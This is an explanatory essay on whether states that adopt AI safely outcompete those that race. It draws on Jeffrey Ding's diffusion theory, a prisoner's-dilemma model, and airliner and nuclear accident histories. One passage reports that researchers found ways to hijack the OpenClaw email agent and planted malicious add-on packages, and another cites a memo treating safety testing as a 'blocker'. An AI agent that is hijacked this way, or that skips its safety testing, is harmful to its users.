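# Safe AI adoption and competition between states

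## The argument and the terms it needs

States compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to adopt AI, which means putting it to regular use in firms, public services and armed forces. Diffusion is the spread of a technology across the sectors of an economy or from one country to another.

Analysts disagree about how safety affects a state's position in this competition. Some hold that the advantage will go more to states that use AI widely and safely than to those that invent it, and that the adoption gap (the difference in how widely or deeply countries use AI) will grow. Others hold that competition pushes every state to cut safety. The disagreement matters in practice because investing in safety means giving up money, time, computing power or speed to make a system less likely to cause harm.

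### The case for safe adoption

The argument that safe adopters will win has four steps.

1. Using AI raises a country's output and its military capacity.
2. Those gains build on one another.
3. Unsafe use leads to failures, bans or distrust, which interrupt adoption.
4. States that adopt AI safely therefore pull ahead of the rest.

The argument begins with how widely countries use AI, which its defenders consider a better basis for comparison than who has the best model. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* argues that the advantage goes to countries that get from invention to widespread use, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) makes the same case from economic history in *The Innovation Fallacy*. Both rely on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that most sectors use and that keeps improving, such as electricity. Inventing such a technology opens opportunities,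 but Lee (2026) argues in *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* that an economy changes only when the technology spreads through its industries. The term is easy to confuse with "general-purpose AI", which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Such a system can still go unused in most of an economy.

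A country can adopt AI without having its own laboratories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* treats deployment as fairly independent of development. According to the essay, deployment requires internet connections, electricity, good data, interested households, competitive businesses and a supportive government, and much also depends on whether firms use AI to make workers more productive or to replace them.

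Several mechanisms could make the gains compound. Growth gives a state more resources to pursue its aims abroad. Foreign customers bring a country's AI companies revenue as well as training data for their next models. The essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes a domestic loop in which more productive firms pay higher wages and workers spend them. Nguyen's *Assuring Intelligence*, also written for the Council, adds that what governments and companies buy in the next three years will tie them to particular suppliers for a generation.

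Compounding gains at home do not by themselves widen the gap between countries, though. A follower, meaning a state that is behind in the relevant capability, may compound its own gains just as fast, and it can also copy the leader. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes a "rubber-band" effect in which freely available models come close to the best ones within months. For the gap to grow, the leader must have something harder to copy than a model, such as reorganised firms, trained staff or its own operating data.

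The argument depends mostly on the claim that unsafe use interrupts adoption. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse, malfunctions and wider disruption can erode trust and impede adoption. Nguyen's example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages users' email, calendars and messages, which spread quickly in January 2026. Within days, researchers found ways to take it over remotely and more than 230 malicious packages in its official registry of add-ons. Companies have since banned it. Nguyen calls this an adoption ceiling. But OpenClaw also shows that an unsafe product can spread very fast before it reaches the ceiling, which matters if a rival needs only a short lead.

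The mechanism can work without an accident. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said at the US National Defense University that "uncertainty breeds caution", meaning that people who doubt a system are slower to try it (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). He concluded that safety rules would let the government adopt AI faster, and gave early railway standards as a precedent. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) makes a similar case for poorer countries, using the example of M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile payment service whose security and institutional backing reassured its users.

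In these accounts, people act on what they believe about a system, and those beliefs can be wrong. A public may keep adopting unsafe systems until something fails because it trusts them, or hold back from safe ones because it doesn't. Assurance is the testing, auditing and documentation that give users grounds to rely on a system. It may work in one place and fail in another. Nguyen grants that Chinese state certification speeds deployment inside China but argues that buyers in Europe and allied countries do not accept it. Reliable systems can also meet resistance, because they can still put people out of work. The Council on Foreign Relations essay says that mass job losses could bring a political backlash that slows AI for a time.

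The conclusion that safe adopters pull ahead follows only if safety saves more time than it takes. Suppose a careful state spends two months of every year on testing that a careless state skips. Each year, the careless state has a one-in-three chance of an accident that halts its programme for nine months. It loses three months a year on average, so the careful state comes out ahead. If the halt lasts only three months, the average loss is one month and the careless state comes out ahead. If gains compound, time lost early sets a state back more than time lost late, and testing tends to come early. Compounding can therefore support the case for haste as well as the case for care.

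Nguyen answers the objection that assurance is a burden by arguing that compliance costs are one-off or periodic, while a lack of trust compounds. He also expects markets to split between cheap systems without assurance and assured systems for uses where failure is serious, such as health care or finance. In his view, the winner "need not possess the most advanced models", only the ones that others trust. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, likewise expect power to go to the AI suppliers whose products are most reliable and most widely used.

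### The case that competition erodes safety

The opposing argument also starts from the premise that AI brings power. If it does, a state that falls behind is vulnerable, and a rival may get ahead during any month it spends testing. So each state shortens its testing. Its rivals see or expect this and do the same. In the end no state has gained on any other, and all of them run less safe systems. The usual word for this is *racing*, which means choosing more speed and less safety than one would without a rival.

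*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how, when one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, others feel pressure to do the same. Other works extend this sequence to governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics to include "state-like actors" as well as developers, and deploying and applying AI as well as developing it.

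Some people who make this argument recommend the haste. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) told its commanders in a memorandum that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system does and what people want it to do. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

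Others predict the haste and deplore it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country becomes secure by dropping AI safety rules to outrun its rivals the "Regulation Sacrifice". He rejects the three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained by speed will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that the extra speed is worth more to national security than the safety it replaces. He argues that each country's sprint leaves all countries more vulnerable. He also blames the belief's persistence on technology companies that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories. An agreement between rival states would not remove these domestic causes.

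These two versions affect the four-step argument differently. If the Department of War is right, careful states lose, and the four-step argument is false. Abiri could be right even if unsafe use does every kind of damage that Sullivan and Nguyen describe. States would then keep cutting safety even though doing so harms them, or everyone.

US policy has shifted between these positions. Sullivan's speech presented a national security memorandum that required agencies to manage AI risks. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced that memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a turn from governance first to speed of adoption first, though with assurance kept as one of the new memorandum's four pillars. Sullivan also wanted speed, and warned that the country with the best models could still lose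 to one that deployed faster. He and the Department of War disagree about whether testing slows adoption.

### Developing AI and using it

Suppose two bakers compete for the same customers. One spends years designing a better oven. The other waits until the oven is for sale, buys it, and learns to run it all day. The bakers could compete to invent the oven or to sell the most bread with it, and winning one competition does not guarantee winning the other.

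The race to develop AI may have a finish line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) examines whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else, and notes that fear of this could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. The paper also claims that building human-level AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. The case for racing is strongest here, where the winner might gain a decisive advantage and could get there sooner by neglecting safety. Just Security describes the race to use AI, by contrast, as a contest with no endpoint, which a country has to keep winning. A state that adopts AI a year late loses that year's gains and whatever they would have brought later, but it does not lose everything.

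States also differ in which race they can enter. According to oiip, the United States and China compete for first place in building frontier models, while other countries need only capabilities that are good enough for their purposes, which they can get without building such models. Official documents often blur the race to build models with the race to use them. The US AI Action Plan, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set standards and gain economic and military benefits, and that phrase covers both builders and users. The two races affect each other. Income from users pays for development, and the Department of War wants its forces to have the latest models within 30 days of public release. A flaw that a hurried developer leaves in a model could therefore reach a military user within weeks.

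### Private risk and shared risk

A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt endangers mainly himself, so he has every reason to buckle up, whatever other drivers do. A driver with worn brakes also endangers everyone else on the road. If he thinks only of himself, he will put off the repair for too long, because other people bear part of the danger.

Private risk is harm from an unsafe system that falls on the state or firm that chose to use it. The 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica hit more than 20 government agencies and cost the economy about 2.4% of a year's output. Wiaterek and colleagues treat it as an indication of how much weak security could harm a state once attackers have better AI. Shared risk is harm that also falls on states or firms that did not choose the system. Abiri's examples are models that help small groups make biological weapons and systems that no one can control. Economists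 use the term externality for a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. A state that counts only its own losses will avoid private risk but do too little about shared risk.

The two distinctions overlap only loosely. Much of the harm from careless use falls within the country responsible, as when a hospital's diagnostic system fails, while the most serious fears about careless development are about harm to the whole world. But an army's faulty targeting system can kill another country's citizens, and a developer that loses control of a model may be the first to be harmed by it.

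### The prisoner's dilemma

A small game shows why it matters where the harm falls. Two states each choose whether to adopt AI carefully or to cut safety, without knowing what the other will choose. If both adopt it carefully, each gets 5 points. A state that cuts safety gains 3 points from the extra speed but causes 4 points of expected harm, split equally between the two states. In each cell, the first number is State A's result and the second is State B's.

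| | B adopts carefully | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts carefully** | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| **A cuts safety** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by cutting safety and 5 by being careful. If B cuts safety, A gets 4 by cutting it too and 3 by being careful. Cutting is better for A in either case, and B faces the same choice. So both cut and get 4, when they could have had 5 if both had been careful. This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Both cutting safety is an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own choice, though all of them may do better if they change together.

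If all 4 points of harm fall on the state that causes them, a state that cuts safety gains 3 points and loses 4. Each state is therefore careful whatever the other does, and each gets 5 points in equilibrium. Competition does not damage safety in this version, which is the one the case for safe adoption assumes.

Rivalry can bring the dilemma back even when all risk is private. Suppose a state that cuts safety also takes 2 points from its rival, perhaps by winning its export customers. Cutting alone now yields 5 + 3 − 4 + 2 = 6 and leaves the careful state with 3. If both cut, the transfers cancel and each has 4, which is the original table again. In general, cutting safety pays when

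*g* + *t* > *s* × *H*,

where *g* is the gain from speed, *t* the amount taken from the rival, *H* the total harm and *s* the share of that harm which falls on the state that cuts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the motives for racing along similar lines, into a shared-hazard part and a contest part, and adds a third for impatience.

In Sullivan's view, unsafe systems do not speed up adoption for long, which implies that *g* is small or even negative. The Department of War takes *g* and *t* to be large. They disagree partly about the safety-performance tradeoff, which is how much speed or capability a state must give up for a given gain in safety. The game is far simpler than relations between states, which interact repeatedly, monitor one another and can make agreements. Formal models of AI races add some of these features.

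### Which evidence bears on which claim

The four steps need different kinds of evidence, and so does the rival prediction that states will cut safety.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI raises output and military capacity | Histories of earlier technologies; productivity data; military experience | Wide use with little gain, or gains that stay with the inventor |
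| The gains build on one another | Growth models; adoption statistics over several years | Followers catching up |
| Unsafe use interrupts adoption | Histories of dangerous technologies; records of accidents and bans; trust surveys | Unsafe technologies that spread without a lasting check |
| Safe adopters pull ahead | Comparisons of careful and careless states over time | Careless states that stay ahead after counting their accidents |
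| Competition makes states cut safety | Game theory; experiments; the record of governments, developers and armed forces | Rivals that keep their safeguards under pressure |

None of these settles a claim alone. Adoption statistics count users, but a high count can come with shallow use and no gain in output. In comparisons between countries, rich states tend to have more of everything, including computers, regulators and skilled workers, so a link between safety rules and wide adoption need not mean that one causes the other. A game-theoretic model can show what follows from its assumptions about *g*, *t*, *s* and *H*, but their values have to come from other sources. Experiments observe choices directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. But they played for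 themselves, whereas a government decides through ministries, budgets and elections.

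## Whether adopters or inventors gained most from earlier technologies

The case for safe adoption depends on countries being able to gain from technologies they did not invent. Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes the fullest historical argument that they can. Ding examines three industrial revolutions to see what they imply for competition over AI. In each, he argues, the country that came out ahead was the one that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy, whether or not it led in inventing it.

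In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast interview by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Ding says he wants to know how new technology made a country more productive than its rivals, meaning that it produced more from a given amount of labour and capital. He says he isn't offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise. He chose productivity because it sustains long-run growth. He also follows the historian Paul Kennedy, who found that countries win economic leadership first and convert it into military and diplomatic influence later.

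### How a general-purpose technology raises productivity

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. When factories first adopted electricity, they used each motor to drive a group of machines. Owners later gave every machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the whole factory. Ding says they used electricity intensively only after this change. To do so, they also needed central power stations, which depended on steam turbines. Productivity rose across the US economy about four decades after the electric dynamo arrived.

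Every industry that adopts a general-purpose technology has to work out changes like these for itself, so the gains come late, but they reach many sectors. Light use does not bring these gains. Ding told ECIPE that it isn't enough for one employee to play around with ChatGPT.

Ding thinks that how fast a country makes these changes depends mainly on its *skill infrastructure*, the education and training that widen the base of engineers who can work with a particular technology. Training turns scattered know-how into standard knowledge that an ordinary engineer at a food company or bicycle factory can apply. Close ties between universities and industry also matter because they carry new methods to the people who will use them. Ding told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on the channels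 between a country's Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities.

Ding accepts that other things affect the speed of adoption, such as established interests and the willingness of firms to reorganise. He concentrates on engineering skills partly because he can compare them across a whole economy. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that the other factors are hard to measure and vary between industries.

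### The rival account

According to leading-sector theory, the older explanation, a country rises by dominating invention in a new, fast-growing industry and collecting monopoly profits from it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote that great powers had become dominant "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes this line as the view Ding set out to overturn.

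If the leading-sector theory is right, a leading industry should lift its country almost at once, and growth should be concentrated in one or two industries, whereas Ding expects slower gains across more of the economy. A government that believes in leading sectors will cultivate its best scientists and try to stop their inventions leaking abroad, while one that believes Ding will train large numbers of competent engineers.

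In two of Ding's three cases, the theories also pick different winners.

| Period | Leader in the new industry | Leader in diffusion, according to Ding | Who took or kept the productivity lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Britain (cotton textiles) | Britain (iron machinery) | Britain |
| Second industrial revolution, about 1870–1914 | Germany (chemicals) | United States (machine tools and interchangeable parts) | United States |
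| Computing, 1980s and 1990s | Japan (consumer electronics, key semiconductor components) | United States (computers across the economy) | United States |

### The three cases

Both theories predict that Britain would lead in the first industrial revolution, so the case can only help to show how Britain won. Ding argues that cotton grew quickly and drew most of the attention, but that the gradual spread of iron machines through the rest of the economy brought larger gains. He gives more credit to the many Britons who knew some applied mechanics than to inventors such as James Watt. Many learned it outside universities, at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. Another common explanation is Britain's cheap coal, but Ding replies that the Netherlands also had cheap access to coal by the time iron machinery took off, and it did not industrialise as fast.

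The second industrial revolution is a better test of the theories. Germany dominated world production of synthetic dyes, and the United States sent its best chemistry students to German universities for doctorates. Yet it was the United States, not Germany, that overtook Britain in productivity. Ding attributes this mainly to interchangeable manufacturing, making parts so alike that any copy will fit. American firms used it for sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Universities supported by federal land grants trained mechanical engineers across the country.

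The United States similarly gained from German discoveries in chemistry without taking over the German industry. Schools such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned basic chemical processes into a general discipline, chemical engineering, which industries from petroleum to food preservation applied.

Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American officials in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan reached about 90% of US productivity and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding attributes the stall to Japanese businesses being slower to computerise, because the country had too few software engineers. Japan had built centres of excellence at certain universities but had not spread the training widely. Its centralised university system was slow to change what it taught and attracted few foreigners.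 American universities set up computer science programmes more freely and attracted many immigrants.

Ding told ChinaTalk that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's stall. This weakens his explanation considerably, because a long slump would hold down both productivity and spending on computers. Japan's case shows that leading in new industries wasn't enough to overtake the United States, but it is weaker evidence that a shortage of software engineers was the reason.

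The Soviet Union gives the argument some further support. It ranked very high in number of scientists and research spending, and it launched Sputnik, but its planned economy spread new methods poorly. Ding cites a 1969 report in which the US Central Intelligence Agency had already noted this weakness.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding applies the same reasoning to China. He says a country has a *diffusion deficit* when it is much better at producing inventions than at spreading them. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) measures China's deficit, and *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) presents the result to the US Senate's intelligence committee. Ding sorted the indicators in the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation and diffusion. Research spending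 by a country's top three firms counts towards innovation, for example, and links between businesses and universities count towards diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group, so a lower number is better.

| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China ranked nearly level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. The United States also ranked lower in diffusion than in innovation, and country size may explain part of both gaps. A very large country can easily have three excellent universities and three firms with big research budgets while its average business is ordinary. A comparison with other large countries would show how much of the diffusion deficit is specific to China.

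Ding also gave the senators figures showing that China trailed the United States in adopting information technology. More than 85% of US firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. He acknowledged that mobile payments and high-speed rail had spread very quickly in China, but he considered these exceptions.

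To measure skill infrastructure, Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. The United States had 159 and China 29 in 2020–2021. In his ChinaTalk interview, recorded in the same year as the testimony, he put the numbers at about 400 and 100, so the size of the gap depends on how one counts. The measure also fits the theory awkwardly, because Ding wants to know how many ordinary engineers a country can train, and a university can train thousands of them without publishing at a top conference.

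All these data predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and China has changed since then. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that Chinese language models trailed foreign ones by "years, not months", a judgement that now looks outdated. By April 2025, in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he acknowledged the momentum behind DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. He still thought the United States was better placed, because it had more institutions that could train ordinary AI engineers and stronger links between universities and companies. He said it was too early to tell whether China would adopt AI well on a large scale, and noted that many Chinese companies still did not use cloud services.

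Chinese organisations have begun to adopt AI with some enthusiasm. In March 2025 Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica podcast, asked Ding whether strong technology companies and freely available models might be closing the deficit. With free models, a small firm no longer has to pay a developer for access, but it still needs engineers to fit a model into its work. Ding told ECIPE that some Chinese hospitals' announcements about DeepSeek were publicity stunts. Later in 2025 he wrote that the United States was well positioned to win the race to diffuse AI but that its policymakers were preoccupied with stopping leaks to China. He also warned them against shutting out Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), a podcast summary from December, reports the same emphasis on implementation over invention.

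David Kang, an international relations scholar, infers from Ding's own evidence that China may have more capacity to catch up than the deficit suggests. Ding's book attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising productivity rather than to more workers, machines or schooling. But China could copy a great deal from abroad in that period, so the figure doesn't show how well China will spread a technology that is new everywhere.

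### Objections to the theory

Kang's comments appear in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate on the book that includes Ding's replies. Drezner now agrees that scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he objects that Ding's theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can say in advance which technology will turn out to be general-purpose. If green technology ends up with more uses than AI, a country that trained AI engineers will have trained the wrong people. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many different fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents.

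Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a similar problem about skill infrastructure. If we recognise good training institutions only by the fact that diffusion followed, the explanation is circular. In his reply, Ding concedes that he doesn't specify which arrangements work, and notes that they have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond faster to new demands, but leaves this for others to test. One chapter of the book helps by comparing computerisation and software training across a wider set of countries, which tests whether skills promote diffusion. The claim that diffusion then decides which great power leads still depends on the historical cases.

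Two of those cases separate the theories, and the United States won both, but it was also much larger than Germany or Japan. Kang argues that Japan had too few people ever to match the American economy. Ding answers that Japan had about half the US population, that its output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level, and that its total output reached 71%. These figures can't all be on the same basis, since half the people producing 85% as much each would give about 43% of US output. The 71% probably reflects a strong yen. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to overtake the United States in total output, but his argument doesn't explain why Japan also failed to catch up in productivity, which is what Ding set out to explain. Population size also doesn't explain Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution, since France had many more people.

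The long delays also make it hard to attribute a country's growth to technology. Over 40 years, wars, financial crises and changes of government can alter growth too, and three cases are too few to average out their effects.

Drezner also finds the theory "devoid of politics", because it leaves out the choices and tradeoffs that governments face. Ding accepts that the politics are hard. Training engineers for every industry gives small benefits to many people, who have little reason to campaign for it, while the few who benefit from support for a single industry are determined to get it. Because of this pressure, a government could agree with Ding and still fund the national champion.

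Wei and Solingen also ask what happens to a country that adopts widely but depends on foreign platforms. Ding told the Senate that his argument applies mainly to economic growth, and that invention may deserve priority where the concern is control of supply chains, prestige or military power. A state could gain productivity from imported AI and still be vulnerable if a foreign supplier cut it off.

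The theory by itself also does not predict a widening gap between countries, because followers can borrow technology too. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad, and adds that latecomers sometimes adopt faster than pioneers.

### Whether AI will spread at the pace of electricity

Ding proposes measuring diffusion from when 1% of an early-adopting sector uses a technology to when the median sector reaches 50%. He says studies of electricity and information technology find that this interval has shortened somewhat but still lasts several decades. For AI, he counts from 2012, when a program called AlexNet showed that deep learning could beat older methods of recognising images. If AI took 40 years, as the dynamo did, its main economic effects would arrive around 2052, or around 2032 if it took half as long. Ding expects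 no huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts first.

Ding has also granted that his predictions may be "a bit outdated in a software-based world", since a company can send a new program to all its customers at almost no cost. Reorganising work remains slow, however. Fredrik Erixon, who interviewed him for ECIPE, suspects that it may even take longer than it used to, because a modern hospital has far more trained staff whose work would have to change. Ding cites research from 2015 which found that new methods were passing more quickly between leading firms in different countries, while the gap between leading firms and the rest of their own economies had grown. If that is still true, it is now easier to bring a technology into a country than to spread it through the economy.

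AI could differ from electricity by helping with its own adoption, and this would affect the theory more than speed does. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI's ability to replace workers could itself drive its diffusion. Countries needed engineers to redesign factories around electric motors. If AI systems can do much of the work of fitting AI into a business, a country with few engineers could buy the engineering skill that Japan lacked in the 1990s. Skill infrastructure would then matter less, and access to computing power and the best systems would matter more, which would shift the advantage back towards the inventors.

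### Safety in the theory

Ding's theory does not include safety as a factor. He compares countries by how widely they trained engineers and spread the use of machines, but does not examine whether more careful countries did better. His separate research on safety concerns nuclear weapons and military software.

He has linked safety to adoption in passing. He told ChinaTalk that sensible regulation could make the spread of AI more sustainable, and said accidents had derailed the adoption of nuclear energy. In the ECIPE interview he suggested that prudent regulation might bring Europe more trust over the long run, while accidents could destroy trust in the United States and China. He also told the Senate that US rules on AI would not let China race ahead. These remarks fit the argument for safe adoption, but his three historical cases don't test them. A careless country with many engineers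 would still adopt AI faster than a careful one with few, unless accidents slowed its adoption more than the engineers sped it up.

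## Whether safety helped or slowed the adoption of dangerous technologies

Accidents have interrupted the adoption of airliners, nuclear reactors and driverless cars, but others sometimes lost more than the companies and countries that had the accidents. A careful producer can gain from a rival's accident if customers and regulators blame only that rival and turn to other producers, but it loses too if they blame the technology as a whole.

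*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) asks why drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from reaching the market early. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these arrangements raise *s*, the share of the harm that falls on whoever cuts safety.

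### Airliners

In May 1952 the British Overseas Airways Corporation began carrying passengers in the de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet airliner. No American jet airliner entered service until 1958. Duncan Sandys, the British minister of supply, hoped to make aircraft one of the country's main exports, and said Britain's future as a great nation might depend on it.

A Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953. In January 1954 another broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC grounded its Comets, modified them and resumed flights in March, although investigators had not found the cause. Two weeks later a third Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate to fly.

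To find the cause, investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate repeated flights. The fuselage burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The cause was metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated stress, which engineers did not yet fully understand.

De Havilland had spent heavily on testing the Comet, including for fatigue. It had put a section of fuselage through more than 16,000 cycles of pressure, which it took to represent about 40,000 hours of service. But the company had already exposed the same section to much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal around its weak points. The section therefore lasted far longer than an ordinary Comet would, and the company was misled by the result. This makes the Comet a poor example of a careless producer losing to a careful one.

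The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in 1958, a few weeks before the Boeing 707. By then de Havilland had lost most of its lead. It built 114 Comets of all types, while Boeing built 1,010 of the 707 and the closely related 720, and Douglas built 556 DC-8s. The American companies had studied the Comet's failures and designed their aircraft to avoid them. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled American manufacturers telling him that they would have had the same failures if de Havilland had not gone first. His account suggests that Boeing and Douglas benefited more from entering the market later than from taking greater care.

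They had other advantages. The first Comets carried 36 passengers, and the 707 carried several times as many, which lowered the cost of each seat. Boeing spent $16 million on a prototype before it had a committed customer, but the US Air Force then bought tankers developed from it. American airlines also gave both companies a large home market. The Comet might have lost to larger aircraft even without the crashes, though probably not so quickly.

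The Comet accidents hurt Britain much less as a user of jets than as a maker of them. BOAC ordered Boeing 707s in 1956 and could keep up with foreign airlines by flying American aircraft. The Comet is therefore evidence that a country can lose its lead in producing a technology because of an accident. It is only weak evidence that a country will fall behind in using a technology if it starts with an unsafe product, because an airline can change its supplier.

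The Lockheed Electra, an American airliner with propellers driven by turbine engines, shows how a regulator can limit the interruption that accidents cause. Two Electras lost wings in flight, in September 1959 and March 1960. Three days after the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Agency restricted the aircraft's speed but let airlines keep flying it while investigators looked for the cause. Lockheed announced the cause in May, and the agency lifted its restrictions in January 1961. Finding the cause cost $2.5 million, and modifying the aircraft cost another $25 million. Passengers did not lose confidence in turbine engines generally.

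Aviation's safety institutions do not always stop competition from making aircraft less safe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes a flawed control system on Boeing's 737 MAX to rivalry and time pressure. Boeing was trying to match a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. The system could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. China's regulator grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did, and most other countries followed China. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

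Boeing's accidents cost it billions of dollars, and Airbus overtook it in deliveries. But Airbus already had years of unfilled orders, so many airlines that wanted new aircraft still had to wait for Boeing. A careful rival can profit from another company's accident only if it has the capacity to serve the customers who leave.

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) uses aviation to test whether competition leads companies to cut AI safety. Hunt found little sign of a race to the bottom. Companies and regulators had been slow to let AI perform functions whose failure could cause a crash. Regulators certify conventional flight software partly by checking how it will behave in specified conditions, which is much harder for a system that learned its behaviour from data. Hunt recommended more public investment in methods for testing such systems.

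His study suggests that strong regulation can restrain competition, but also that safety requirements can delay adoption when nobody knows how to meet them. Aviation regulators could draw on decades of accident investigations and had only a few large manufacturers to supervise. AI software for offices has no comparable history of investigations, and its developers are not limited to a few large companies.

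### Nuclear power

Countries far from the plants changed policy after each of three nuclear accidents, even where the radiation did them no measurable harm. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 spread fallout across Europe, and some British sheep farmers faced restrictions until 2012. The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 followed an earthquake and tsunami.

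| Accident | What happened to nuclear power at home | What happened in countries without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Regulators required costly changes; US utilities started almost no new projects for three decades | Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power; France kept building |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The Soviet Union abandoned many projects but kept other reactors of the same type running | Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990; Japan and South Korea kept building |
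| Fukushima, 2011 | Japan had shut every reactor by May 2012 and later restarted some | Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last in 2023; China paused approvals for about 19 months, then resumed |

After the Chernobyl accident, people blamed nuclear power in general for one country's failure. The reactor could become more reactive as its cooling water turned to steam, and it lacked the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. Italian voters turned against nuclear power even though Italy did not use this design. A government that had paid for safer reactors got little credit for them.

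The accidents weren't the only reason that countries stopped building reactors. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, while interest rates and construction costs were rising. Germany had already agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, though it extended its reactors' lives a few months before Fukushima. Austrians voted in 1978, before any of the three accidents, not to open a completed plant.

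Countries' responses to nuclear accidents also depended on their other sources of energy. A country with plenty of coal or gas could abandon reactors more easily than France, which had little of either and a state-owned utility committed to nuclear power. An accident can therefore lead an already hesitant government to give up nuclear power but have little effect on one with few other sources of energy. Comparing countries' policies before and after an accident exaggerates its effect if costs and domestic politics were already turning against nuclear power.

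After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities feared that another accident at any company's plant could lead the government to shut all of them. Within a year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Operators from both sides of the Cold War created a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989. US law also requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the responsible owner's insurance, which gives each owner a financial interest in the others' safety.

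American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. Better maintenance and training contributed to the increase, as did longer experience and pressure from newly competitive electricity markets. Safety work may therefore have helped companies get more from the plants they already had, but it did not lead them to build many new ones.

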